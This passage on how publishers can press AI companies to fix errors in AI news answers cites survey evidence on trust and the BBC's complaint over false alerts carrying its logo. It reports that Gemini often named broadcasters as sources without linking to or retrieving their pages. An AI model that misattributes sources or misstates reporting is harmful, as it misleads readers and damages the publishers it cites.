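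Publishers also have some influence because AI assistants rely on their credibility. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes survey evidence that people's trust in AI answers depends on the news brands the answers cite. This gives AI companies a reason to cite the BBC, but not necessarily to represent its reporting accurately. When they make mistakes, the publisher shares the blame. In separate BBC research, 42% of UK adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

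Pressure also works better for well-known organisations. Apple could hardly ignore false alerts under the BBC's logo, but a local newspaper or a broadcaster in a less widely spoken language would struggle to attract the same attention. If companies mainly fix the errors that the largest English-language outlets report, other publishers will benefit only from fixes that also apply to their content.

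Complaints are therefore likely to achieve most when one fault causes many errors and outsiders can check the repair. Gemini, for example, often named broadcasters as sources without linking to their pages. If the software let Gemini name an outlet as its source only when it had retrieved that outlet's page, most of these errors would disappear in every language. The broadcasters reported the fault in October 2025 but have not published a new round of the test, so the public doesn't know whether Google has fixed it.
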